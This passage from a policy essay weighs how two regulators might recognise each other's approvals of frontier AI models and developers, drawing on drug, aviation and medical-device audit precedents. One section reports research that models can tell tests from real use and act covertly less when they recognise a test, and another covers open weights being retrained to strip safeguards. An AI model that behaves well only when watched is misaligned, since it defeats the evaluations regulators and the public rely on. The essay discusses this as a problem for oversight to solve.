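Under the drug agreement's time limits, B might not receive A's report on Northgate's model until day 30. If B spent ten days reading it and then asked for another test, A could take until day 55 to reply. A three-week test starting then would end on day 76, about when Northgate might release its next model. If Northgate released its next model as soon as GPT-5.2 followed GPT-5.1, that model would be out before the report was due.

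The 70-day limit is less of a problem because it applies to assessing a regulator, not a product. B could assess A before Northgate applied and use the result for years. The timing therefore suits recognising the licence much better than recognising the model approval.

Delays as long as those in aviation's slower cases would be unworkable for AI. The HondaJet took 167 days, more than twice the average gap between models, and Canada took six years with the Gulfstream G500 and G600, about 28 times that gap. Neither figure is typical, but GAO found that none of the five procedures set a deadline for technical validation. Two foreign regulators told GAO that they often had more applications than they could review at once. B could write a 30-day deadline into law and still miss it if it had too few testers.

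Frontier models would also be poor candidates for the quicker routes, because almost all of them would count as the "innovative and higher-risk projects" on which the FAA says it and EASA have agreed to concentrate. Even for aircraft, the second authority's work has shrunk slowly. FAA records show that in 2015 the US–EU oversight board wanted to cut its involvement to 20% by 2022, but the current target for technical validation is still 25%.

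Northgate could save more time by applying to A and B together, as aircraft manufacturers can. B would choose its subjects early and see A's results as they came in. For small updates, B could repeat only the affected tests. Anthropic's chief executive has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. If the same wait applied to release, B would have roughly the time it needs.

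### The Medical Device Single Audit Program

B could accept an audit of Northgate by a private body that both regulators oversaw, instead of sending its own inspectors or relying entirely on A's. Medical device regulators already do this through the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which began as a pilot in 2014.

A maker of insulin pumps, for example, hires an approved auditing organisation to check how it designs, makes and monitors its products. One audit can cover the requirements of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2022). *Using MDSAP in reliance* (Ishibashi, 2026) reports that auditors carried out 31,426 of these audits between January 2018 and May 2025, and that 15 organisations can now do them.

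The five regulators jointly decide which organisations to recognise:

1. They review an organisation's application and documents.
2. They inspect its head office, and other important offices if necessary.
3. They watch it carry out three audits.
4. They decide together whether to recognise it.
5. They assess it every year and watch at least one more audit each time, then decide in the fourth year whether to renew its recognition.

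During a witnessed audit, the regulators' staff may not help or coach the auditors. They judge the auditors' work, not the manufacturer's. They grade any fault they find in the auditing organisation from 1 to 4, and a fault that recurs within the cycle normally goes up a grade, according to IMDRF's *MDSAP Assessment and Decision Process for the Recognition of an Auditing Organization* (2021).

Manufacturers pay for their own audits, which gives auditors a reason to please them. IMDRF's *Requirements for Medical Device Auditing Organizations for Regulatory Authority Recognition* (2016) sets rules meant to limit this. Auditing organisations may not sell consultancy to the manufacturers they audit, and an auditor who used to work for a manufacturer must wait three years before auditing it. Nobody may lead more than three audits in a row at the same site. Someone outside the audit team must approve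 the result. Auditors who discover fraud must report it to the regulators within five working days.

Each country decides how to use the reports. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate for medical device licences, according to Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)*. The FDA can use a report in place of a routine inspection. South Korea, an affiliate member, can review documents instead of visiting, unless the auditors found one fault of the most serious grade or at least two of the next. In 2025 it waived 40 initial visits on this basis, according to a Korean official's slides published with Ishibashi's.

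The program could work for Northgate's developer licence. A and B would jointly recognise several AI evaluators and watch them work. Northgate would hire one to check its security, its incident reporting and whether it followed its own testing procedures. Both regulators would get the report, and each would decide whether to license the company. They could also ask the evaluator to follow up a whistleblower's complaint, as the FDA can with device auditors.

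This would change the position of evaluators such as METR, which now works inside Anthropic by invitation. Under MDSAP, the manufacturer's contract must let regulators observe audits, see the relevant records and share them with other governments that have confidentiality agreements. A similar contract would stop Northgate from redacting the evidence A and B needed most.

Some of the program would be harder to copy. MDSAP auditors use an established international standard for quality systems, and A and B would first need to agree on a similar standard for AI developers. With only a few competent evaluators, A and B would also find it difficult to rotate them or exclude those who had recently advised Northgate. In a 2024 Japanese survey cited by Ishibashi, 85% of respondents said MDSAP had reduced their on-site audits and 67.5% saw a cost benefit, but these findings don't show that it makes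 devices safer.

The program would not provide a model approval either. The IMDRF requirements exclude both the review of a device before it goes on sale and the regulators' final decisions on its safety, because the countries' rules for these still differ too much. Five regulators with long experience of medical devices agreed to share audits of companies but kept product decisions for themselves, and A and B have even more reason to start that way.

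### Immature tests

Critics could object that one country's approval is worth little if nobody yet knows how to show that a model is safe. With recognition, several countries would then rely on the same uncertain judgement. The failed drug agreement of 1998 is a warning, since the FDA tried to judge foreign inspectorates before it had decided what standard they had to meet.

The objection is strong against accepting A's decision on the model, but weaker against accepting A's findings. If A's testers get the model to produce a working cyberattack, B can learn of this danger without repeating the test. If they fail, B learns much less, because better testers might have succeeded. B could therefore readily accept A's evidence of danger and check its evidence of safety more closely.

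This problem affects the licence less, because inspectors can find out how many people have access to Northgate's weights without a mature science of AI evaluation.

### Few developers in few countries

Mutual recognition saves a lot of work when thousands of factories supply many markets. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so B might as well inspect them itself, and A may have nothing to gain from recognising B.

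Aviation has fewer major exporters than this objection implies. According to GAO, more than 90% of the roughly 1,000 imported aviation products that the FAA validated between 2019 and 2021 came from the EU, Canada and Brazil. Recognition can therefore be useful even with few exporters. But those products gave the FAA and its partners far more practice than A would get from approving a few models a year.

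Countries without their own AI testers would gain the most. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists differences in governments' capacity as one reason for international cooperation, and finds that cooperation has strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring and risk management. Such a country could rely on A without asking A to rely on it, but it would have little influence over A if A became careless.

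### Lenient regulators

If a licence from A let developers sell in B, they would have a reason to move to whichever recognised country had the most lenient regulator. A's government might also go easy on Northgate to keep its jobs and taxes. This is a serious problem because a company can move its registered office more easily than a factory.

Aviation rules limit this by requiring manufacturers to apply first to their home authority. A and B could similarly assign each developer to the country where most of its senior researchers work and where it keeps its weights. B could also impose its own conditions on Northgate and limit its recognition of A if A's standards fell. These measures would reduce the incentive to move but not remove it, particularly if A was too important for B to suspend.

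### Models that behave differently when tested

Regulators assume that an aircraft will respond to its controls the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but AI models may behave differently when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use much better than chance, though less well than people. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly when they recognised they were being tested.

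A second set of ordinary tests in B might not help, because the model could recognise those as tests too. This problem would exist without mutual recognition, but recognition would make a mistake in A more harmful. B could ask for tests that closely resemble real use, examine how the model works internally, and compare the results with incidents after release. It should also keep its approval provisional until it has seen how the model behaves with real customers. The FAA and EASA learn from faults reported in service, but they don't expect an aircraft to behave well during certification and differently afterwards.

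### Weights that nobody can recall

Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, Northgate could let anyone copy its product by publishing the model's weights. B could suspend the model the next day, but people in B and elsewhere would still have copies and could retrain them to remove the safeguards. A recall would be useless, and so would most of the protections in the drug and aviation agreements.

Testers can prepare for some of this. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to retrain the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the retrained model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI already offered without publishing its weights. B could ask A to require a similar test, but the results would give little information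 about the effects of better retraining methods that someone might invent later.

Publishing weights should therefore need a separate approval, even if A has already approved the model for use over the internet. B would need to take part before A decided, because B would have nothing to suspend once the weights were published. The drug and aviation agreements don't give an importing country a veto over the first approval, and A is unlikely to offer one. A could more easily agree to notify B in advance, run B's tests and answer B's objections before Northgate published the weights.
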